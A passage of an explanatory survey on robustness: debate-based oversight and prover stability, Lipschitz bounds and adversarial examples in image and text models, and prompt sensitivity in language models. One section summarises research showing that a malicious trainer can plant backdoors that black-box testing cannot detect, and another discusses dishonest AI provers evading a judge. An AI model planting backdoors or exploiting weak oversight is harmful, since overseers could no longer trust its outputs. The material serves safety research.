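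An honest prover needs a stable argument to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in a July 2026 revision. Suppose the prover has split a claim into q subclaims. The split is ρ-stable if, for every joint probability distribution over the answers,

P(main claim comes out wrong) ≤ ρ · (largest probability that any one answer is wrong).

For example, suppose the main claim is that most of the q subclaims are true, and at least three quarters of them are. Then at least q/4 answers must be wrong to overturn the main claim. If each answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong answers is at most εq, so the probability that q/4 or more are wrong is at most 4ε. The split is therefore 4-stable for any q, even if the errors tend to occur together.

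If all q subclaims must hold, ρ equals q. The estimator can label exactly one of 20 true subclaims false, chosen uniformly at random. Each answer then has only a 5% chance of being wrong, but the main claim always comes out false.

This case also shows the problem with the original definition, which limited errors in each answer's probability given the earlier answers. If the first 19 subclaims are true, the last must be false, so that conditional probability is completely wrong. The original definition therefore did not rule out this strategy, although the prover sees an error of only 5% in any one subclaim. Three of the paper's authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the mistake.

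An honest prover with an unstable argument can lose this way, because the reward for exposing a 5% error may be too small. The prover needs only one stable argument for a claim, but some true claims may not have one, and the protocol rejects them.

The protocol is still safe, because the proof that dishonest provers lose does not use stability. The proof shows that some estimator can always choose probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth, so the prover earns almost nothing by pointing out supposed errors. However, the proof constructs this estimator using the true answers, so it does not provide a way to train one. The estimator's computation also grows as q · 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, so going from 5 subclaims to 10 multiplies it by about 65,000. The guarantee covers average payoffs over many questions, not the verdict on each one.

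Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With d rounds, getting a useful training signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates, compared with q^d if a critic challenges subclaims at random. For five rounds, q = 20 subclaims and ρ = 4, that is about 1,000 debates instead of 3.2 million. If every subclaim must hold, ρ = q and the advantage disappears.

### Proofs, contracts and code

A mathematical proof fails if any step fails, so it is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest. That would help with problems that divide cleanly into mathematics and evidence, but many problems do not.

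The paper on doubly-efficient debate uses contracts as its motivating example and cites multimillion-dollar losses caused by misplaced commas. Contracts are a harder case, close to the worst for K, because a single comma can ruin one. Debate can still check a contract efficiently if each clause has a clear right answer, but not if the clauses are open to interpretation and all of them must be sound.

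Whether a debate about code is stable depends on the claim being debated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a prover could supply many overlapping tests, so that doubts about one test would not matter much. Such tests can support a claim that the program usually works, but a claim that it contains no exploitable bug depends on every part of the code and can be false because of a single untested input.

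Scientific conclusions are often more stable. Researchers who combine many studies routinely drop each one in turn to see whether the result changes. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explain the original version in *Prover-Estimator Debate* and say that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence. But the judge needs a reason to believe that the evidence is independent, since ten articles may all rely on the same faulty dataset. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how many questions have stable arguments in practice.

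Barnes, replying to their post, argued that the protocol does not solve her original examples. She had wanted a way to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. She also said that honest debaters in her experiments with people had run into unstable arguments, though they might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Irving agreed that the question needs more experiments.

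### A single prover needs stability for safety

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second AI system, but its main protocols need a comparable assumption. The computation must be ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. In one protocol, the prover cryptographically commits to a full list of questions and answers and proves that this list leads to its conclusion. The judge then checks 2/ε randomly chosen answers.

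With ε = 1%, the judge checks 200 answers. If more than 1% are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If 1% or fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the conclusion is still correct. But suppose the conclusion depends on all 1,000 answers and the prover has falsified one. The 200 checks miss it about 80% of the time, and the judge then accepts a false claim, even though a critic could have pointed to the error.

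Chen and colleagues suggest making computations robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces accidental errors, but it does not make a conjunction robust against a dishonest prover. If five people answer each of the 1,000 questions, the prover can reverse one result by falsifying 3 of the 5,000 answers, or 0.06%, compared with 0.1% before. The redundancy has to be in the argument itself, so that the conclusion still holds even if the results for several questions are wrong.

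Another of their protocols drops the robustness assumption and needs only one query, but it requires the source of answers to be a low-degree polynomial. A database can be encoded in this form, but there is no obvious way to do the same for human judgement.

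## What adversarial examples show about image classifiers

Researchers can test the smoothness premise directly on image classifiers, because they have the networks' weights and can search for small changes to an image that have large effects. Brau and colleagues recount that two groups did this independently. Battista Biggio and colleagues evaded classifiers by maliciously altering the inputs. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), found that changes too small for people to notice could make deep classifiers misclassify images, and named the altered images adversarial examples.

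Szegedy and colleagues also calculated a Lipschitz bound for each layer of a network trained on ImageNet. They pointed out that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that any exist. Every ordinary feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but whether that constant is small enough to give a useful guarantee depends on the trained network.

### Loose bounds and steep slopes

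A large calculated bound on a network's Lipschitz constant may mean that the network's output can change sharply or only that the calculation is loose. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports bounds of about 2,510 for AlexNet and 9.67 trillion for GoogleNet, two early ImageNet classifiers. The highest rate of change found among the sampled images was 0.0073 for AlexNet and 0.048 for GoogleNet. Each network's true Lipschitz constant lies between its two figures.

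An adversarial example proves that a network is steep, because it sets a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, L. By the margin theorem, if a change of length r closes a margin M, then L is at least M/(r√2). In the ordinary network that Brau and colleagues examined, a change of length about 0.07 closed a margin of 10.2, so L is at least about 103. A better calculation could not have certified the image tested against changes larger than about 0.07.

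Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks. The upper bound was the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the lower bound was the steepest slope at any training image they checked. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the two bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

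To see which bound was closer to the true maximum slope, they trained a small network on a problem with two input variables, where they could check a million points covering the whole range. The lower bound was 136, the steepest slope they found was 144, and the upper bound was 389. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they made a million new images by blending the 1,000 where the slope was steepest, and the slopes typically rose by less than a factor of two. The lower bound therefore seems to describe behaviour near real images fairly well, but it cannot support a certificate, which requires an upper bound.

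### Training and width

Ordinary training makes networks steeper. Khromov and Singh trained two simple networks, one with 256 neurons per hidden layer and one with 65,536. During training, the lower bound on steepness grew 63-fold in the narrow network and the upper bound grew 66-fold. In the wide network, they grew 40-fold and 10-fold. This may be partly because the usual classification loss keeps falling as a network spreads its scores further apart, but that cannot be the only reason, since the bounds also grew when the networks were trained with squared error.

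In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the Lipschitz bounds rose with width until the network was just large enough to fit all its training images, then fell as the network grew further. Test loss followed a similar curve, a pattern called double descent. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), by Gamba and colleagues, reports the same peak in the upper bound. A plausible explanation is that a network with barely enough parameters can fit every training point only with a function that changes sharply, while a larger network can fit the same points with a smoother one.

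Khromov and Singh also shuffled some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The slopes rose with the share of shuffled labels as long as the network could memorize them, and fell once it no longer could. A low Lipschitz constant can therefore mean that a network has failed to learn. For example, a network that gives every image the same scores has a constant of zero.

Extra width does not make ordinary networks robust. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a wide network that classified 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly but had zero accuracy under attack.

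### A smooth and accurate classifier exists

One explanation for these failures is that images of different classes lie so close together that no classifier could be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested this by finding the closest pair of images with different labels in each of four datasets, measuring distance by the largest change in any single colour value.

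| Dataset | Usual attack size | Closest training images with different labels | Closest test and training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every gap is more than twice the attack size, so no altered image can be within attack range of two images with different labels. The house-number figure leaves out three bad training images of 73,257, and the ImageNet subset also contained a few duplicates and very noisy images.

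Yang and colleagues then proved that such gaps make a smooth and accurate classifier possible. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give each label i the score

fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest image of class i) / r,

and choose the label with the lowest score.

1. Moving x by a distance s changes its distance to any class by at most s, so every score has the Lipschitz bound 1/r.
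2. At an image of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2.
3. A move shorter than r leaves the score for y below 1 and every other score above 1, so the answer stays the same.

For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27 levels out of 255, compared with an attack of 8 levels.

The proof uses every image that could belong to each class, but a training program has only a sample. It can produce a classifier that separates the training images by class but misclassifies new ones. Yang and colleagues found this problem in practice. The most robust training methods they tested produced classifiers that were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

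### Why the smooth classifier is hard to learn

A robust classifier can exist and still require far more data than an ordinary one. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) proves this with an artificial problem. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the same number as in CIFAR-10, each input has 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each 1 or −1, and a fixed rule assigns a label to every combination. The last coordinate is a tiny number whose sign also gives the label.

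An ordinary classifier can always be right by using only the sign of the last of the 23 coordinates. An attacker can erase that coordinate with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn how the label depends on the other 22. These have 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, and knowing the label for one doesn't help predict the label for another. The training data covers at most 1.2% of them, so averaged over all possible rules, no learning method can exceed about 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

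CIFAR-10 shares part of this structure, although real photographs have rules that are easier to learn. Prach and Lampert ranked the directions in which its images vary, from most variation to least. When they deleted the top 512 directions, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot use such faint differences, because its output would have to change a lot in response to a small change in the input. The top 16 directions contain about 72% of the variation, but an ordinary network that used only those reached 43% test accuracy.

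The next experiment used images that kept only the top 16 directions and the faint ones. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy on these images, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy. This is good evidence that ordinary networks can classify images accurately by using details that robust networks have to ignore.

Lack of capacity does not explain the poor results. A network with an enforced bound of 1 could fit almost every CIFAR-10 training image with a certified radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Another design reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at the standard radius of 36/255, depending only on the training loss. Doubling the number of training images added about five percentage points of certified accuracy. Extra computation on the same images helped much less.

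### The law of robustness

Model size may still limit robustness on larger datasets. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs many more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than to fit it at all. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples in d dimensions. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, meaning the average squared error that even the best possible predictor would make on new data. If the model's training error is below σ² by at least ε, then with high probability

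L ≥ c · (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

where c hides a constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The parameters are not astronomically large, and a small change in them causes only a limited change in the function. This is itself a smoothness assumption.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays close to its average, with P(|f(x) − average| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−dt²/(2aL²)) for some constant a. Uniformly random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
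- The labels contain some noise. Without it, a small model might happen to contain a smooth function that fits perfectly.

The idea of the proof is clearest when every label is 1 or −1 at random and the fit must be exact.

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. Its outputs cluster around their average, so it cannot often equal both 1 and −1. For at least one of these labels, the chance of a match on a random input is at most about exp(−d/L²).
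2. That label occurs in a constant fraction of the n examples, so the chance that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants.
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This chance is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

For example, if 60,000 images vary in 100 dimensions and we ignore the constants in the bound, a model with 60,000 parameters needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10. Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this minimum, so it falls to about 3.2 with 600,000 parameters and to 1 with 6 million.

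Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real data, though they called the comparison highly speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, but the digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. If the effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the law suggests that a robust model needs 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, similar reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. These estimates depend heavily on the effective dimension, which nobody knows how to measure reliably for this purpose.

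The law gives only the minimum size a model needs to be smooth, so a larger model may still be steep. It also covers only models that fit some of the noise in their training data, so it might not apply if training stops earlier.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness* (Das et al., 2024) later extended the result from squared error to other losses, including the one that most classifiers use. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) dropped the isoperimetry assumption and proved a weaker limit, of order √(n/p), for any data in a bounded region. On such data, a number of parameters proportional to n might be enough. The paper also proved a limit of order n^(1/d) that holds for any number of parameters. For MNIST, n^(1/d) is only 1.01 with 784 dimensions and about 2.1 with 15, so this limit matters mainly for enormous datasets with few dimensions.

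*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting noisy training data smoothly also does not guarantee robustness on new data. Suppose the label noise is 0.25, the training error is 0.09, and an attack can change the output by at most 0.1. The average error on attacked training examples is then at most (√0.09 + 0.1)² = 0.16, but on new examples it is at least 0.25 because no predictor can anticipate random noise.

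For CIFAR-10, the evidence suggests that data currently limits robustness more than model size does. Prach and Lampert's networks were already large enough to fit the training images robustly, and enlarging LipNeXt without adding images reduced its certified accuracy. These results do not contradict the law, which applies to slopes measured on inputs rescaled to a length of about 1 rather than on raw pixel values. But if researchers add much more data, nd grows, and networks may need more parameters to fit the data smoothly.

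### Confident answers to noise

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. For each class, they consider the set of images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in almost every direction, almost any image is close to it and needs only a small change to enter it. In a simplified model with 3,072 dimensions, the average squared distance from a random point to such a set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set went from few dimensions to all of them.

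To measure these sets, the researchers started from images of random noise and adjusted each one until the network classified it confidently. For the wide network with no robust accuracy, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. Across 18 networks, the sets had fewer dimensions as robustness increased, but even the most robust networks had sets with about 250. The adjusted noise sometimes looked like a recognizable horse, dog or deer, but only for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

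The correlation is clear, but it does not show that high dimension causes fragility. Random noise already varies in every dimension. If a network is so steep that slightly adjusting a noise image makes it confident, the adjusted images will still be mostly noise, so they will have a high dimension too. The measured dimension may therefore partly result from the steepness it is supposed to explain. In a test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the dimension was as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", which supports this explanation.

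### Progress against attacks

Adversarial training is the most successful way to make image classifiers more robust without proving that they are. It alters training images to fool the network, then teaches the network to classify the altered versions correctly. The standard CIFAR-10 test lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers run AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and count the images that the network still classifies correctly, though a stronger attack could lower that number.

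Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues reached 74% on this test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Training their best network took 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They also trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the results. The formula predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching that would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network used.

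That estimate applies to the training methods of 2024 and extrapolates far beyond the experiments, so a better method could make it obsolete. But progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 75.28% as the highest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, from a network that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly.

Robust networks are also still less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared them with ordinary networks of the same architecture and found average losses of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Yang and colleagues proved that a better classifier exists, but not that current training can find it, so these losses do not refute their theorem.

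These scores are not directly comparable with certified accuracy. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels moves it a Euclidean distance of about 443/255, more than 12 times the standard certified radius of 36/255. The scores for adversarial training therefore cover much larger changes, but only for attacks that researchers have tried.

Some of the remaining errors occur on altered images that no longer fit their original label. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that about 10% of all attacked test images had this problem, which would also limit people to about 90% accuracy. This is compatible with the gaps that Yang and colleagues measured, because those gaps are between the images in a dataset, and the altered images can lie within them. At 8 levels, a classifier that never changed its answer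 would sometimes be wrong, so the test requires too much smoothness for some images.

### What black-box testing cannot rule out

AutoAttack gets much of its power from access to a network's weights. A customer who can only submit inputs and read the answers has a harder time testing the network, especially if the supplier is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model and then change its answer to an input by altering that input slightly. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of black-box testing can distinguish the backdoored model from the original.

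This limit is stronger than the one on random testing because it holds even if the tester chooses each input based on earlier answers. Passing every such test therefore cannot establish that a model from an untrusted supplier is smooth. For some training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even a tester with the weights and the training data cannot detect the backdoor. They did not show that ordinary models contain backdoors.

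Even if a network has a backdoor, a valid certificate guarantees that no trigger within the certified radius can change the classification. But a small radius does not show that a network has a backdoor, because networks trained without one also get small radii.

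## How smoothly language models respond to their inputs

Text cannot change gradually the way the pixels of an image can. A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector, and passes the vectors through many layers to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The vectors can change gradually, so Lipschitz bounds apply to these layers much as they do in an image classifier, but this does not show that the bounds are useful for actual text.

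### Why attention has no global bound

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose attention layers combine information from different tokens. In a simplified attention layer, the output for token i is a weighted average of all the vectors,

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼxⱼ, with weights Pᵢⱼ = exp(xᵢ · xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xᵢ · xₖ).

Tokens whose vectors have a large dot product with xᵢ get most of the weight. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that this standard form of attention has no Lipschitz bound. Three tokens, each represented by a single number, are enough to show why.

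1. Put the first token at 0 and the others at R and −R. Every dot product with 0 is 0, so all three weights are 1/3 and the first token's output is 0.
2. Move the first token slightly towards R. The weights now favour R, and they shift faster the larger R is. The slope at 0 works out as the variance of the three numbers plus 1/3, or (2R² + 1)/3.
3. For R = 10 the slope is 67, and for R = 100 it is about 6,667. Since R can be any number, no L is large enough.

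With R = 100, moving the first token by 0.01 changes its output from 0 to about 57.5. Kim and colleagues designed an attention layer that has a bound by basing the weights on the squared distance between vectors. Most language models still use dot products.

### Bounded inputs and longer texts

The proof relies on vectors of unlimited size, but in a real transformer, a normalization step rescales every vector before it reaches the attention layer, so the vectors stay inside a ball whose radius R depends only on the model's weights. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa et al., 2025) adds that a model's input space is finite in practice, so its inputs have a maximum size even without normalization.

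Inside the ball, attention has a local Lipschitz bound. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for n tokens

L ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(4n + 1) + n),

where A and V are matrices built from the layer's weights and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. If ‖A‖, ‖V‖ and R all equal 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000, so it grows with the square root of the length. This growth has a simple cause. If every token gives most of its weight to the same token, moving that one token moves all n outputs at once, and n equal changes have a combined Euclidean length √n times as large as one of them.

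Castin and colleagues then measured the slope of individual attention layers in two older models, BERT and GPT-2, on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. The slope grew roughly as n^(1/4), so making a text 16 times as long about doubled it. When they constructed difficult vectors as inputs, the slope grew at the worst-case rate of √n. The trained version of GPT-2 was an exception, because its slope could grow faster than √n. Longer inputs to that model seem to produce larger vectors, which raises R, so this faster growth is consistent with the theorem.

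These slopes are for single layers, on texts far shorter than current models accept. A bound for a whole model would also have to include the normalization step, which divides each vector by its size and is therefore very steep for vectors near zero.

### Training a transformer with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) built transformers in which every operation has a Lipschitz bound. They removed normalization, scaled down the dot products in attention and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. Transformers normally add a layer's output to its input, which can double the bound at every layer even if the layer itself has a bound of 1. Newhouse and colleagues avoided this by taking a weighted average of the two instead.

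The larger models had 145 million parameters and were trained to predict the next token of internet text. An ordinary model predicted 39.4% of tokens correctly.

| Enforced Lipschitz bound | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

The last model also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one.

The factor of 10²⁶⁴ is a product of worst cases, like the layer products for image classifiers, and nobody observed an output change that large. In the most accurate model, each weight matrix could have a norm of up to 16, so two matrices in a row could amplify a change more than 200-fold. The bound for an attention layer also depends on the maximum possible size of its inputs, which grows from layer to layer.

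On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the most accurate model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that their bound is loose. That is plausible, but a model with small activations can still respond sharply to small changes in its input.

As with image classifiers, dividing the scores by a constant would lower the bound without letting any certificate cover larger input changes. With a margin of 10, the most accurate model's certificate would cover changes of only about 10⁻²⁶³, far less than the difference between any two tokens.

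Results were better on an easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text, where a transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy. Its loss was lower than that of a standard reference model, though the reference may not have been carefully tuned. Theory doesn't rule out larger successes. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) designs transformers that are Lipschitz by construction and proves that they can approximate any function that meets the same limits. The paper doesn't train any, and nobody knows whether a function within those limits can predict the next token well.

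### What smoothness means for text

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite, and every function on a finite set of inputs has a Lipschitz constant, so every language model is Lipschitz on these prompts. Assuming that a model is Lipschitz on text is therefore informative only if the assumption specifies how large the constant can be and how distance is measured.

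Suppose distance is the number of edits between two texts, and the output is the probability of each answer. Two different texts are at least 1 apart and a probability can change by at most 1, so L = 1 is a valid bound for every model, even one that answers at random. But this bound can't certify that the leading answer will stay the same after even one edit. Each edit could lower the leading answer's probability by L and raise a rival's by L, shrinking the margin between them by 2L. Since the margin is never more than 1, a certificate for one edit requires an L below ½.

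Adding one letter at the start of a sentence can change the character at almost every position, which makes the Hamming distance large. The Levenshtein distance is only 1, because it counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Luo and colleagues describe the Levenshtein distance as a principled basis for Lipschitz bounds on text.

Neither distance measures meaning. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is unsafe" are two edits apart, while "This medicine does no harm" is much further from the first sentence but means nearly the same. A model that classifies the first two sentences correctly must change its probability of "safe" from near 1 to near 0 over two edits, so its L is at least about ½. With an L that large, a global bound can't certify any text against even a single edit. A local bound could still work for texts where no small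 edit reverses the meaning, but someone would have to identify those texts first.

The alternative is to measure distance by meaning, but the guarantee then depends on the people or model judging which texts are equivalent. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the language model as a function and uses a Taylor expansion, which uses the slope at one prompt to predict how the output will change. These predictions are most reliable when the prompts' vectors are close together, so they may be less reliable for a paraphrase, which can replace every token.

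Edit-distance certificates are most useful for tasks where spelling rarely matters, such as sorting news by topic. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) show how to calculate a Lipschitz bound in Levenshtein distance for convolutional text classifiers. During training they divide each layer's output by its bound, so the whole classifier has a bound of 1. On a news dataset with four equally common topics, the classifier was correct and certified against one edit for 38.80% of articles, and against two edits for 13.93%.

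A program that labels every article "sport" would be right 25% of the time, however many edits an attacker made. Against two edits, it would beat the trained classifier. The method is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ones, but it covers small convolutional classifiers, not transformers. *CERT-ED* (2024) instead obtains edit-distance certificates by randomly changing the text, which also works for models whose internals can't be inspected.

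### When the model is too smooth

Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a form of continuity for a large class of transformers. For every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0, independent of prompt length, such that if two prompts have the same length and last token and differ in at most a fraction δ of their tokens, their next-token probabilities differ by at most ε. The theorem covers models whose position information stays within fixed limits, including the most common designs.

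The proof uses the fact that attention takes weighted averages over tokens. Suppose no token can get more than 100 times the weight of any other. Then one changed token accounts for at most about 1% of the average in a 10,000-token input, but could account for about half in a 100-token input.

The theorem gives no value for δ, and the ratio between two tokens' weights can be far greater than 100 because the weights are exponentials. Castin and colleagues' figures for BERT and GPT-2 imply that vectors of realistic size, pointing in the least favourable directions, could give one token at least e²⁰⁰ (about 10⁸⁷) times the weight of another. The proven δ could then be smaller than one token's share of any prompt that anyone will ever write, in which case the theorem would still be true but would not limit the effect of changing one word.

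Pasten and colleagues therefore tested how models behave in practice. When they changed one digit in a string of 190 zeros, none of the models they tested changed its prediction for the next digit in any of 100 trials. That was harmless, but in a second test, a small change to the input should have changed the answer. They took 100 short Python functions, made a second version of each with a one-token syntax error (for example, "for" in place of "="), and asked the models whether each version would compile. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters changed its answer in 21% of the pairs, and Phi-4, a model trained largely on code, changed its answer in none.

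The models were small and had to answer immediately. Larger models in the same family responded to more of the errors. The theorem also may not apply to a model that writes out a chain of reasoning first, if the number of steps grows with the length of the prompt. The experiment is good evidence that stability can be a fault, but we can't infer much from it about the best current models.

### Separating chance from wording

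Other experiments have found the opposite fault, in which models change their answers when only the wording or format changes. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found a gap of 45.48 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, which is now an old model.

Comparing a model's answers to two wordings of a prompt can confuse the effect of the wording with the effect of random sampling. Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they calculate, and smoothness concerns how those probabilities change with the prompt. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly under each of two wordings. If someone runs each wording once, the two answers will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the change of wording had no effect. Comparing answers can separate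 the two effects only if each wording is run repeatedly.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests in ways meant to preserve their meaning. For each type of change, they recorded how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost under the worst variant.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Characters added around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
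|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos lowered every model's performance, while paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions clearer. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason.

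A model's average accuracy can stay the same under paraphrase even if the model is not smooth. For example, a paraphrase might turn 5% of answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right. Romanou and colleagues therefore split the variation in correctness into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from the same question being answered correctly under some wordings but not others. The second part was as much as half of the total for some models. But they ran each prompt only once, so some of that part may be chance, which makes it an upper limit on the effect of wording.

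*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides some evidence in the other direction. It tests models on dilemmas such as a rainstorm that catches both an unframed watercolour and a dog in a waterproof coat. Four models answered 262 of these questions in their original wording and in a paraphrase, with four runs of each paraphrase. None showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living subject first. Repeated runs are better than a single run, but this test also compares averages, so opposite changes on different questions could cancel out.

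### Reliability across repeats and variants

The most recent large test is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), which contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper uses these runs to calculate a model's chance of being right once, of being right four times in a row on one question, and of being right four times in a row on all four questions in a family.

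| Model | One attempt | Four attempts at one question | Four attempts at each question in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 86% on the strictest measure.

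Some of this drop is expected, since 16 correct answers in a row are harder to get than one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, it would pass about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong nearly every time. Chance accounted for more of the drop in other models. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

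The consistent failures look more like the jumps that a smoothness assumption rules out. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and solved the other three every time. Different models often failed the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that variant, and 11 on the other three questions combined.

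This still doesn't isolate sensitivity to wording. The variants change names, layouts or details, and the correct answer can change with them, so a model may fail a variant because it is slightly harder. About three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image. On text-only families, the top nine models passed 83% to 97%. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday questions.

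Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high helped much more in mathematics and symbol manipulation, where its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% of families, than in vision, where it rose from 66.8% to 69.9%.

### Agents and compounding differences

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by searching files, running programs and reading the results. Each action becomes part of the input for the next step, so changing one action can change every later input, just as a controller's command changes the state it responds to next.

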